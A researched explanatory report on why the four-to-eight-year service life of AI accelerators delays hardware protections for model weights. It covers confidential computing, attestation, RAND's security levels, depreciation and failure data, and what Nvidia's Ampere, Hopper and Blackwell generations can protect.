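# How the service life of AI chips delays hardware security in data centers

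## Why protecting model weights depends on the chip

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are specialised chips for training and running AI models. Operators install them in data centers, by the hundred thousand in the largest clusters, and typically keep them for four to six years. Chips running a model hold its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Newer accelerators contain circuits that make copying harder, but nobody can add circuits to a chip after it is made, so new protections of this kind reach a data center only as new chips replace old ones.

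Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than using it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, can remove safeguards built into the weights. However, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS, notes that weights are harder to leak than ideas, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation.

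### From storage to accelerator memory

Protecting model weights on disk is fairly simple. The weights are stored as encrypted files, and a separate key management service holds the key, so someone who copies the files can't read them. This protection fails if an attacker gains use of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, describes an attacker who takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, edits one access policy, and can then use the key service to decrypt them.

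Weights are harder to protect while the model is running. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, which normally requires the weights to be decrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at this scale and treated full decryption as a requirement.

In an ordinary server, a loading program fetches the key and decrypts the weights into host memory, the memory attached to the server's main processor. The hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read them there, as can the host's operating system and anyone who administers it. In a rented server, the cloud company can read anything in host memory unless that memory has special protection, according to *Security Model*, documentation from Cohere, a company that sells hosted AI models. An intruder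 who obtains an administrator's privileges can read just as much.

The weights travel from host memory to the accelerator over PCIe, which connects it to the main processor. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor can leak these transfers too. A person with physical access to the machine can also capture them with a bus analyzer, an instrument that engineers use to debug new chips. It sits between the two ends of a PCIe connection and records everything that passes. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) treats this as the easiest attack to picture.

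The weights end up in the accelerator's own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. They stay there for as long as the model is in service, because a language model must often load its weights from memory again to produce a single token, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards institute NIST. The weights rarely fit on one accelerator. The Hopper GPUs that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of them. The accelerators exchange intermediate results and, in training, updates to the weights over links such as Nvidia's NVLink.

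Host software can access accelerator memory unless something prevents it, and debugging ports offer another way in. The baseboard management controller is also a risk. It is a small separate computer on the motherboard, with its own network connection, that technicians use to administer the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator fails to clear the memory after a job, a later tenant on the same hardware may find remnants of the earlier tenant's data.

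### What each protection stops

An attacker who controls the host could present a software imitation of a GPU, or a real GPU with altered code, to obtain the weights. The *root of trust* is the part of the chip meant to prevent this. It contains a secret key fused into the silicon, which an imitation lacks, and the boot ROM, which is the first code to run and can't be rewritten. The chip's other protections depend on the root of trust, so if the key leaks, an attacker can forge whatever the chip is supposed to certify.

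*Firmware* is the low-level code that starts and controls a device beneath the operating system. Its maker can usually replace it with a signed update. Attackers also want to replace it, because malicious firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. To prevent this, *secure boot* makes the chip check the maker's signature on the firmware at every start and refuse to run anything without a valid one. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, hardware also prevents changes to the firmware from the moment it loads until the next reset. However, a signature proves only who wrote the firmware, not that the version is recent or that the operator has chosen the right settings.

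The main defence against a hostile administrator or hypervisor is the *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The hardware blocks even the operating system's kernel from reading the area's memory and disables the debugging tools that would let an outsider watch the program run. Engineers call running a workload in a TEE *confidential computing*. A *confidential virtual machine* is a TEE that holds an entire virtual machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide this on server processors, encrypting the virtual machine's memory with keys that, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hypervisor and host never possess. The host can still switch the virtual machine off.

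A confidential virtual machine protects the weights for only the first part of their route, because they then go on to the GPU, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out. The GPU needs *memory isolation*, which means hardware rules that block the host and other devices from reading its memory. Isolation stops software from reading the data but doesn't encrypt it, so someone who gets past the rules and probes the memory physically can still read it. Nvidia's H100, for instance, encrypts its PCIe traffic but not its own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

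*Link encryption* prevents both a bus analyzer and the hypervisor from reading the weights in transit. On Nvidia's GPUs, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firmware first agree on a session key. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with that key and places them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory where an observer sees only ciphertext. The GPU fetches the weights and decrypts them inside its protected memory. A counter that changes with each message ensures that identical data encrypts differently each time and that a recorded message fails if an attacker resends it. An authentication tag reveals any alteration in transit.

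According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode also limits the management controller to basic information about the card's health and turns off the debugging port. When the session ends, a reset deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the system can access it, which keeps the next tenant from reading leftover data.

### One attestation, step by step

A model owner also needs to know that these protections are present and switched on. *Attestation* is a signed report from the hardware that a remote party can check before handing over the key to the weights. It stops an operator, or an intruder posing as one, from claiming protections that are missing. The procedure below combines the accounts in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

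1. **Measurement.** As the system starts, it computes a hash of the code it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The server's processor vouches for the confidential virtual machine in this way, and the GPU for its own firmware and settings.
2. **Signature.** A program inside the confidential virtual machine asks the key service for the model's decryption key, and the service demands evidence. The processor and the GPU each supply a report of their measurements, with a signature that leads back to the root of trust. The evidence can also include a public key that the virtual machine has just created.
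3. **Check against reference values.** A verifier traces each signature to the chip's maker, then compares the measurements with a list of known good ones. For Nvidia GPUs the list comes from Nvidia. Intel offers a verifier that runs locally, and even that one relies on Nvidia's service for the reference values.
4. **Release of the key.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key with the fresh public key and sends it over. Only the virtual machine that created the public key can open the message. It decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

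*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a proposed internet standard, would have the key service release secrets only when every component in the report is trusted and bound to the others. Under that rule, one GPU with outdated firmware can prevent the whole virtual machine from decrypting the weights. Checking measurements also makes the operator depend on the chip's maker for as long as the chip is in use, because the verifier needs the maker's reference values for that model and firmware version to compare them with.

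A successful attestation establishes which code is running, but not whether that code is free of flaws. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes several dangers from the scope of confidential computing, including physical attacks, flawed inference software inside the virtual machine, a compromised administrator of the key service, and side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing or power draw.

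### RAND's five security levels

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on who wants the weights. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority, and RAND considered it out of reach in 2024. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the top level into detailed requirements.

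Special hardware becomes essential at SL4. Attackers at this level know of many software flaws that vendors don't, so the defender has to assume that they can take over the host. RAND therefore stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the critical points and calls for protection built into hardware. It asks for confidential computing that meets three conditions. First, the TEE must withstand physical attacks. Second, the key that decrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think this effectively requires running the key service inside the TEE too. Third, the TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers.

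RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not yet meet the first condition. Nvidia has since said that confidential mode addresses "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the PCIe bus, but that "sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. Hopper and Blackwell therefore still don't meet at least part of RAND's condition, even with every feature switched on, and data centers have to rely on guards and locked rooms to prevent the remaining attacks.

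Some defences do not depend on the accelerator. RAND describes a server whose output is limited to 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, extracting one terabyte of weights would take about 285 years. Such a tight limit suits a few researchers better than a public service with millions of users, and it does not prevent theft of the hardware. The experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly over rate limits and also disagreed about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, but that it was not ready for production in mid-2024. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each able to hold if the others fail, so the chip's protections would be one layer among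 several.

### Circuits, firmware and settings

The protections in an accelerator differ in how easy they are to change later. The fused key, the boot ROM, the engines that encrypt traffic and the rules that isolate memory are circuits. Other protections are firmware. On Hopper GPUs, for example, Nvidia's driver at each start loads part of the code that manages a confidential session, so Nvidia can revise that code for GPUs already in service. Still others are settings, such as confidential mode, which the operator has to turn on and which works only in a server whose main processor supports confidential virtual machines.

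Changing a setting requires a restart, and changing firmware requires an update from the maker, but adding a missing security circuit requires a new chip. A partial workaround is to attach an accelerator without these circuits to the main processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) and let only that TEE communicate with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement "not airtight" because the weights still travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

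IAPS makes a similar point about data centers as a whole: building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. For accelerators, the start is the design stage, because engineers must settle the circuits before the factory makes the first chip. An operator who buys a server at the end of 2026 and runs it until the end of 2031 will rely for all five years on circuits designed before the purchase.

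## How long accelerators stay in service

An accelerator has at least four lifetimes, and people who disagree about how long chips last often mean different ones. The *useful life* is the period over which a company writes off the chip's cost in its accounts. The *physical life* ends when the chip breaks and nobody repairs it. The *economic life* ends when running the chip is no longer profitable. The *frontier lifespan*, a measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from a chip's release to the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at publication. Estimates range from two to eight years, depending on the chip and which lifetime is measured.

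### Useful life in company accounts

A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's useful life, and the share it records as an expense each year is called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer useful life therefore raises reported profits for the time being, even if nothing in the data center changes.

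A company's managers choose the number of years over which it depreciates its servers, and its auditors have to agree to it. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that under US accounting rules this number reflects how long the company expects to use the equipment, so two companies can assign different lives to identical servers. The estimates also change. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle commonly used server lives of three or four years in the past and now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026).

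Microsoft raised the assumed useful life of its servers from four years to six in July 2022. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes the company as saying that better software had made its equipment more efficient to run and that the technology had advanced. Microsoft's filings up to fiscal 2026 give a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment, so the company expects some of it to last much less than six years. A further change in July 2026, from 15 years to 25, applies to data center buildings, not chips (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes six years and lengthened its estimate in 2023, but *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* (Elder, 2026) finds too little detail in its filings to tell why. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, adopted six years in 2023.

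Amazon raised the useful life of its servers from five years to six at the start of 2024, then cut it back to five for some equipment a year later. Amazon (2026) now lists five to six years for servers and networking equipment. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI and machine learning, and put the extra depreciation in 2025 at $1.4 billion. This reason suggests that the affected equipment includes AI servers, but Amazon doesn't identify the equipment.

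Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years in the same month. Meta (2025) announced the change for "certain servers and network assets" and expected it to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Its later annual report, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, refers to "most servers". Neither phrase explicitly includes or excludes AI servers, so it is unclear from these documents whether Meta expects its GPUs to last as long as its other machines.

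Usvyatsky has a plausible explanation for this vagueness. When companies extended server lives between 2022 and 2024, they generally set one figure for all servers, and many of their data centers still ran mostly on ordinary processors. They then applied that figure to fleets with a growing share of GPUs. If so, the useful life of five or six years was never based on evidence about accelerators specifically. Usvyatsky expects companies that write off GPUs over six years to follow Amazon and shorten the period.

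A server can stay in the data center after its useful life ends. Amazon's total for property and equipment at the end of 2025 includes assets that it had completely written off but still owned. Companies can also remove equipment early. According to Cooper, Amazon recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges for equipment it decided to retire ahead of schedule.

### How often accelerators break

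Many people repeat the claim that a heavily used GPU lasts three years at most. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to a social media post quoting an anonymous AI architect at Google. The quotation probably came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews, and the architect gave a rough estimate without failure data.

Meta published failure data in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 faults equal 1.34% of the number of GPUs, or about 9% a year. If every fault had destroyed a chip and the rate had stayed constant, a quarter of the GPUs would have been lost after three years and more than 40% after six.

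However, a GPU fault can interrupt a job without permanently disabling the chip. All the GPUs in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one stops the others. The operator takes the affected server out, restarts the job from the last saved copy of the model and examines the GPU afterwards. Some faults disappear after a reset, and others require a repair. Meta counted interruptions rather than the GPUs it eventually scrapped. The run was also short and used fairly new hardware, and electronic equipment often fails more in its first months than in later years. The 9% figure is useful for planning a training run, but the share of chips an operator loses each year is probably lower.

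Records from older supercomputers cover whole service lives. Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran from 2012 to 2019 with its GPUs in stacked cages cooled by air rising from below. Goedecke looks at the bottom cage, which had the best cooling. More than 95% of its GPUs were still working after three years, or an implied loss of less than 2% a year. After six years, more than 90% were still working in the cage's lowest positions and more than 60% in its highest. Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no evidence that the laboratory had to buy a second set. Both machines ran scientific workloads, and newer GPUs draw more power, so the newer GPUs could fail more often.

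Statements from cloud companies also suggest long service lives. In February 2026 the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the oldest of these servers could have been almost six years old. However, AWS may have replaced individual GPUs inside them, and Goedecke suggests that it may also have been drawing on a stock of unused A100s. Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. These could be a small fraction of the original TPUs, since Google's statement, as Goedecke reports it, doesn't include how many it installed or how many have failed. Still, the evidence for a service life of six years or more is much stronger than the evidence for three.

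Replacing failed chips does little to modernise a fleet either. An A100 server has sockets for A100 modules, so operators normally replace a broken module with another A100, which has the same security circuits. They move to a newer generation when they replace the whole server, usually for economic reasons.

### The dispute over economic life

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the US housing collapse of 2008, started a public argument about the economic life of AI chips. He accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by depreciating Nvidia hardware over five or six years. He argued that its economic life is only two or three years because Nvidia releases new chips so quickly. He estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

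Nvidia replied in a memo to financial analysts that its customers base their service-life estimates of four to six years on how long their GPUs have lasted and how heavily they have used them, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). The company has also pointed to a second-hand market in which chips move from training to less demanding work. Rajgopal reports that a year later, at a conference on November 18, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed with Burry's side, saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

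Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates calculates that an H100 earns a profit of $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, according to *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026). Brightman concludes that AI hardware loses its value over about three years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that the company's chips, servers and networking equipment have a useful life of five to six years.

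Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counts as a cost. Brightman counts the purchase price spread over the years, the cost of the capital tied up in the chip, and the expense of running it. That is a sensible way to judge whether the purchase was a good investment. But an operator deciding in the fourth year whether to switch the GPU off has already paid for it and can recover only its resale value. The operator gains by keeping the chip if it brings in more than its electricity, cooling and upkeep cost, and its place isn't needed for a better one. An H100 can therefore fail Brightman's test and still be worth running. Conversely, Rajgopal notes that the fact that chips still work doesn't prove the accounting was right or that the investment paid off.

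Market prices fit both views. By their third year, H100 systems can sell for less than half the price of new ones, according to National Law Review. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, reports that renting an H100 once cost more than $8 an hour but had fallen to about $2.10 by December 2025, while an A100 cost $1.35 an hour. CITP argues that such prices cover little more than running costs and can't justify a useful life of five or six years. But the A100's rent matters for security because it shows that customers were still paying to use the chip more than five years after its release.

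Demand for inference helps keep old chips in service. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises a note by the research firm Alpine Macro, which argued that answering users' queries often does not require the latest hardware and that a larger number of old chips can do the same work. The firm also estimated that software improvements had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at its launch. It expected strong demand from China, including through the black market. A chip may therefore remain in use after its operator sells it, in the hands of a buyer with different security practices.

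Princeton CITP doubts that this second-hand market is large enough. Nvidia's data center sales exceed $115 billion a year, and most companies that want AI rent it from the large cloud providers instead of building their own data centers. A used H100 is of little use to a buyer without power, cooling and trained staff, and the organisations that have these are largely the ones that would be selling. If Princeton CITP is right, more old chips will stay with their first owners or be scrapped.

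### Why scarce electricity pushes old chips out

When power is scarce, an operator may retire a chip that still covers its running costs, because a newer chip could do more work with the same electricity. Goedecke roughly estimates that Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A hall with enough power for 1,000 A100s could then run 500 B100s, which would do the work of 2,500 A100s. An operator with customers for all that computing power would forgo considerable revenue by keeping the old chips, but would have to weigh that against the price of new ones.

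The Titan supercomputer could have kept running when it was retired, but the laboratory got more from spending its money and maintenance effort on Summit. Brightman believes the large cloud companies now do the same on a huge scale, and that only about a third of their capital spending adds capacity while most of the rest replaces older equipment.

The incentive to replace old chips depends on how much more efficient the new ones are, and estimates differ widely. Goedecke's comparison implies that a B100 does two and a half times as much work per watt as an A100. Princeton CITP cites an index on which Blackwell, the generation that includes the B100, is roughly 25 times as efficient as the chips before it. It argues that with a gap that large, running H100s in a data center short of power would make no sense at any rental price. If the gap is closer to Goedecke's figure, an operator might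 reasonably wait until the old servers need replacing anyway.

Rajgopal notes that replacing old chips with new ones may also require new buildings, power supplies and cooling, which takes time and money. An operator that obtains additional power can install the new chips in a new hall and keep the old ones running. It has to choose between them only if its power supply is fixed.

Amazon has retired some equipment early, as the $920 million charge shows, but none of it was an A100 server if the AWS statement of February 2026 is accurate. If so, Amazon kept a generation of GPUs for about twice as long as Burry's estimate of its economic life, even though newer generations were on sale. The case for a life of two or three years is still a serious argument about returns on investment, but it is a poor guide to when chips leave the data center.

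### How long chips train the largest models

Developers move their largest training runs to new chips well before the old ones stop working. Epoch AI combined its databases of AI models and chips to measure the time between each commercial chip design's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when published.

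A chip's frontier lifespan can't be measured while developers still use it for frontier models, so Epoch AI excluded any design with a frontier model published in the previous seven months. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same modern chip were that long or shorter. Five designs from the Nvidia V100 onwards remained, with a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but Epoch AI gives them less weight because developers at that time spread their work over many kinds of chip, with only about two frontier models on each.

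Five designs are a small sample, and one more could move the median noticeably. Epoch AI also didn't know which chips developers had used to train 24 of 88 frontier models, although it worked out that 15 of these would not have affected the result. The end dates are slightly late because developers usually finish training a model weeks or months before publishing it. But if someone uses an old chip for another very large training run, its lifespan will be longer than Epoch AI calculated.

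The measure is based on a chip's last use at the frontier, so many developers will have switched to newer chips sooner. The median is still considerably longer than the one to two years of competitive life at the frontier that Princeton CITP mentions. If the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, follows the median, it leaves frontier training in 2026.

Smaller projects can keep using the same hardware for longer. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis with all the notable models in its database, the range for nine designs from the V100 onwards widened to 0.3 to 6.5 years. The median fell to 2.1 years because this larger group included several less popular chips that soon dropped out of use.

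### Which lifetime matters for security

The frontier lifespan is the best guide to how long a given chip will hold the weights of the largest new models during training. By Epoch AI's figures, a protection introduced with a new chip generation could cover nearly all frontier training after four or five years, if every later generation keeps it and developers switch it on.

Those chips may later serve finished models, and inference exposes the weights at least as much as training does. Older chips can also do this work, since one version of the A100 has as much memory as the Hopper GPUs described earlier. A developer could therefore train its newest model on well-protected chips and then put a complete copy of the weights on much older ones. This means that a chip may still hold weights worth stealing after it is no longer used for frontier training.

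A chip's economic life is more relevant for predicting when an operator will install new security circuits, as long as it means the time until the operator replaces the chip. Companies don't publish replacement dates, so the useful lives they use in their accounts are the closest thing to a public forecast. Five to six years is a reasonable starting point for estimating how fast a new protection spreads through a fleet. The same figures affect the cost of retiring chips early, because a company that removes a server ahead of schedule has to write off the server's remaining book value.

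A chip's physical life determines how long it can remain a weak point, whether with its first owner or a later one, and how long its maker might have to keep fixing its firmware and supplying the reference values that attestation requires. Eight years is a cautious planning figure, given Google's TPUs.

These periods also start on different dates. Epoch AI counts from a chip's release, whereas a company starts depreciating a server when the server goes into service. According to Goedecke, Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 until 2024. An operator that installed one in 2024 and keeps it for six years will still be running it in 2030, with security circuits that Nvidia designed before 2020.

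## What each generation of Nvidia server can protect

Nvidia's Ampere generation has no confidential mode, so an A100 that stays in service until 2030 will lack one until then. Hopper, the generation of the H100, introduced a confidential mode that protects a GPU's memory and its PCIe traffic. Blackwell added encryption of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, and Nvidia says that Rubin protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Each of these protections also requires a suitable host processor and the right software, which has sometimes arrived well after the hardware.

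### Ampere

Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's confidential computing began with Hopper, and Nvidia's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, lists only Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supported. The older A100 therefore relies on ordinary virtualisation. The hypervisor programs the IOMMU, a unit that controls which memory addresses each device can use, so that the GPU can access only the memory of its own virtual machine. This separates customers on a shared server, but it doesn't protect them from the hypervisor, or from an intruder who has taken it over, because the hypervisor controls the IOMMU.

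Moving an A100 to a newer server doesn't protect the model weights from the host. A modern server processor can run a confidential virtual machine and encrypt its private memory, but devices can access only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, which the host can also read. Because the A100 lacks the decryption engines that Nvidia built into Hopper, the virtual machine has to put the weights in these shared pages unencrypted. The weights then travel unencrypted over PCIe to the GPU's memory, which the host can also access because the A100 has no confidential mode.

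### A single Hopper GPU

Hopper's original confidential mode protects one GPU at a time. The hypervisor assigns a whole physical GPU to one confidential virtual machine, and only the driver inside that machine can use it. Nvidia calls this single-GPU passthrough.

It relies on three pieces of hardware. The root of trust checks the firmware and proves the GPU's identity. A firewall blocks the host and other devices from accessing a large region of GPU memory called the compute protected region. The GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out, encrypt and decrypt everything that crosses the boundary using AES-GCM, a standard cipher, with a 256-bit key.

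The server's processor blocks the copy engines from the virtual machine's private memory, so they collect the encrypted data from the bounce buffer, which sits on shared pages. Results return through the same buffer. Nvidia's software also uses it to move data automatically when a program uses more memory than the GPU has. Most programs therefore need no changes, although the release notes for Nvidia's version 580 driver list dozens of functions that fail in confidential mode (Nvidia, 2025).

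Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters. Programmers use these to find slow code, but an attacker could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. A developer mode keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, so a model owner who checks the report will not send weights to it by mistake.

The main limitation is model size, because a GPU in this mode can't exchange data directly with its neighbours and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The August 2025 release let several confidential virtual machines share a server, each with one GPU, but that helps only with models small enough to fit on one chip.

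### Protected PCIe

For larger models on Hopper, Nvidia offers *Protected PCIe*. The hypervisor assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine, along with the four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic between the GPUs. Data still moves between the virtual machine and each GPU through an encrypted bounce buffer. Data moving between GPUs over NVLink is unencrypted, which Nvidia presents as a way to improve performance.

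The mode protects NVLink by giving the whole network of links to one tenant (a customer renting part of a data center). Because no other tenant has a GPU on the same switches, no other tenant's software can receive the traffic. Attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs, so the tenant can check that both are in the right mode. However, an attacker who opens the server and taps the wiring between GPUs could read whatever crosses it, including weight updates during training.

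Protected PCIe also had no way to replace encryption keys in a running virtual machine as of August 2025, although Nvidia's software can do this in Hopper's single-GPU mode. Long-running systems normally replace keys periodically because the GPU must never use the same combination of key and message counter twice. If a counter runs out, the application crashes. Nvidia also warned that an attacker with administrator-level or physical access could collect ciphertext and try to break the encryption. The operator's only remedy was to shut down the virtual machine and start a new one.

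Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four switches, and a tenant must take all eight GPUs even if it needs only three. Eight GPUs are too few for the largest models. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, so a model with one terabyte of weights would have to span at least two servers, and Protected PCIe doesn't cover the traffic between them.

### Blackwell and encrypted NVLink

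Blackwell's most important addition is encryption hardware in NVLink. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, it encrypts and decrypts at close to the link's full speed. Operators no longer have to choose between fast links and private ones, and tenants can share switches without having to trust that nobody else receives their traffic.

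Buyers of the B200, the first widely used Blackwell server GPU, had to wait to use confidential computing across several GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink in August 2025. But according to Nvidia's release notes from the same month, each confidential virtual machine could use only one B200, a limit described as temporary. In the forum thread, a user reported that NVLink disappeared when they gave a confidential virtual machine eight GPUs, and was told that support would come in a later release. The user eventually confirmed that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink under the version 590 driver.

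By 2026, Nvidia had documented confidential computing with encrypted NVLink on up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and its successor, the B300. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists both chips for single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

The most detailed outside test is in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). Yin and Wang, from the confidential computing company Phala, had temporary access to a server with eight B300s. They found that the host could assign a tenant any of 15 predefined groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs in 10 to 20 seconds. When two tenants with two GPUs each ran at the same time, each could see only its own GPUs, and the driver reported that NVLink was encrypted. For tenants with four GPUs, Yin and Wang confirmed that the links were healthy but did not run a computing job. A bug in the host's software prevented them from testing all eight GPUs together, so the evidence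 for the full server comes from Nvidia and from the forum user's B200s.

The available groupings also depend on the operator's software. Nvidia's design for confidential containers, which packages applications for the cluster manager Kubernetes, requires the operator to put every GPU on a host into confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. An operator using this design can't keep half of a server in ordinary mode or divide it between tenants as Yin and Wang did.

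The eight-GPU limit is less of a problem than it was on Hopper because each GPU has more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so eight have about 2.3 terabytes. A model with one terabyte of weights fits in a single protected server, with room left for the data it generates while answering.

Not every Blackwell product offers these protections, so buyers have to check the specific one. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, Nvidia's small DGX Spark computer doesn't support confidential computing, even though its GB10 chip contains a Blackwell GPU.

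### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

Sources disagree about how Blackwell protects data in GPU memory. The hosting company Spheron claims that the H100 and later GPUs encrypt every write to HBM, the high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. Yin and Wang, citing earlier work on the architecture by Gu and colleagues, say that a firewall protects this memory but its contents are not encrypted.

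Nvidia's release notes support the firewall account. Their entries for the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU, are almost identical, but the RTX PRO 6000 entry adds a sentence stating that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory chips. The B200 and Hopper entries have no such sentence. Memory encryption is a strong selling point, so if the B200 had it, Nvidia would have had little reason to mention it only for the cheaper Blackwell product.

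The difference also fits where the memory is placed. The RTX PRO 6000's GDDR7 memory is in separate chips outside the GPU package, and an attacker could try to probe the wiring that connects them to the GPU. The B200's memory is inside the GPU package, where probing is much harder.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper does, however, mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that the GPU's memory is itself encrypted. But the phrase could refer to the keys for data moving between the two memories, and the rest of the white paper describes encryption only where data enters or leaves the GPU. The speed of the B300's memory doesn't settle the question either. Yin and Wang measured only a modest slowdown in confidential mode, which is consistent with a firewall but could also be consistent with a very fast cipher.

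Based on these documents, the B200 and B300 appear to protect their memory with a firewall but not encryption, while the RTX PRO 6000 appears to encrypt its memory. If so, the B200 and B300 share the H100's weakness against an attacker who gets past the firewall or physically reads the memory.

### The GB200 and GB300 racks

Nvidia also sells Blackwell as a rack. The GB300 NVL72, the successor to the GB200 NVL72, has 72 GPUs connected by NVLink and 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors. These racks are designed for the largest models, but their confidential computing support lagged behind that of the eight-GPU servers.

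By May 2026, the server maker Supermicro was already promoting the GB300 NVL72 in *Secure AI*, alongside the eight-GPU B300 server, as a system for confidential virtual machines and containers. However, an April 2026 version of Nvidia's list of GPUs supported for confidential containers includes neither the GB200 nor the GB300.

Nvidia extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks in an announcement on October 21, 2026, and Google Cloud extended its own support to its GB300 machines, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. A buyer at the end of 2026 can therefore reasonably expect some form of confidential computing on these racks, though a buyer who relied on the marketing early that year might not have got it.

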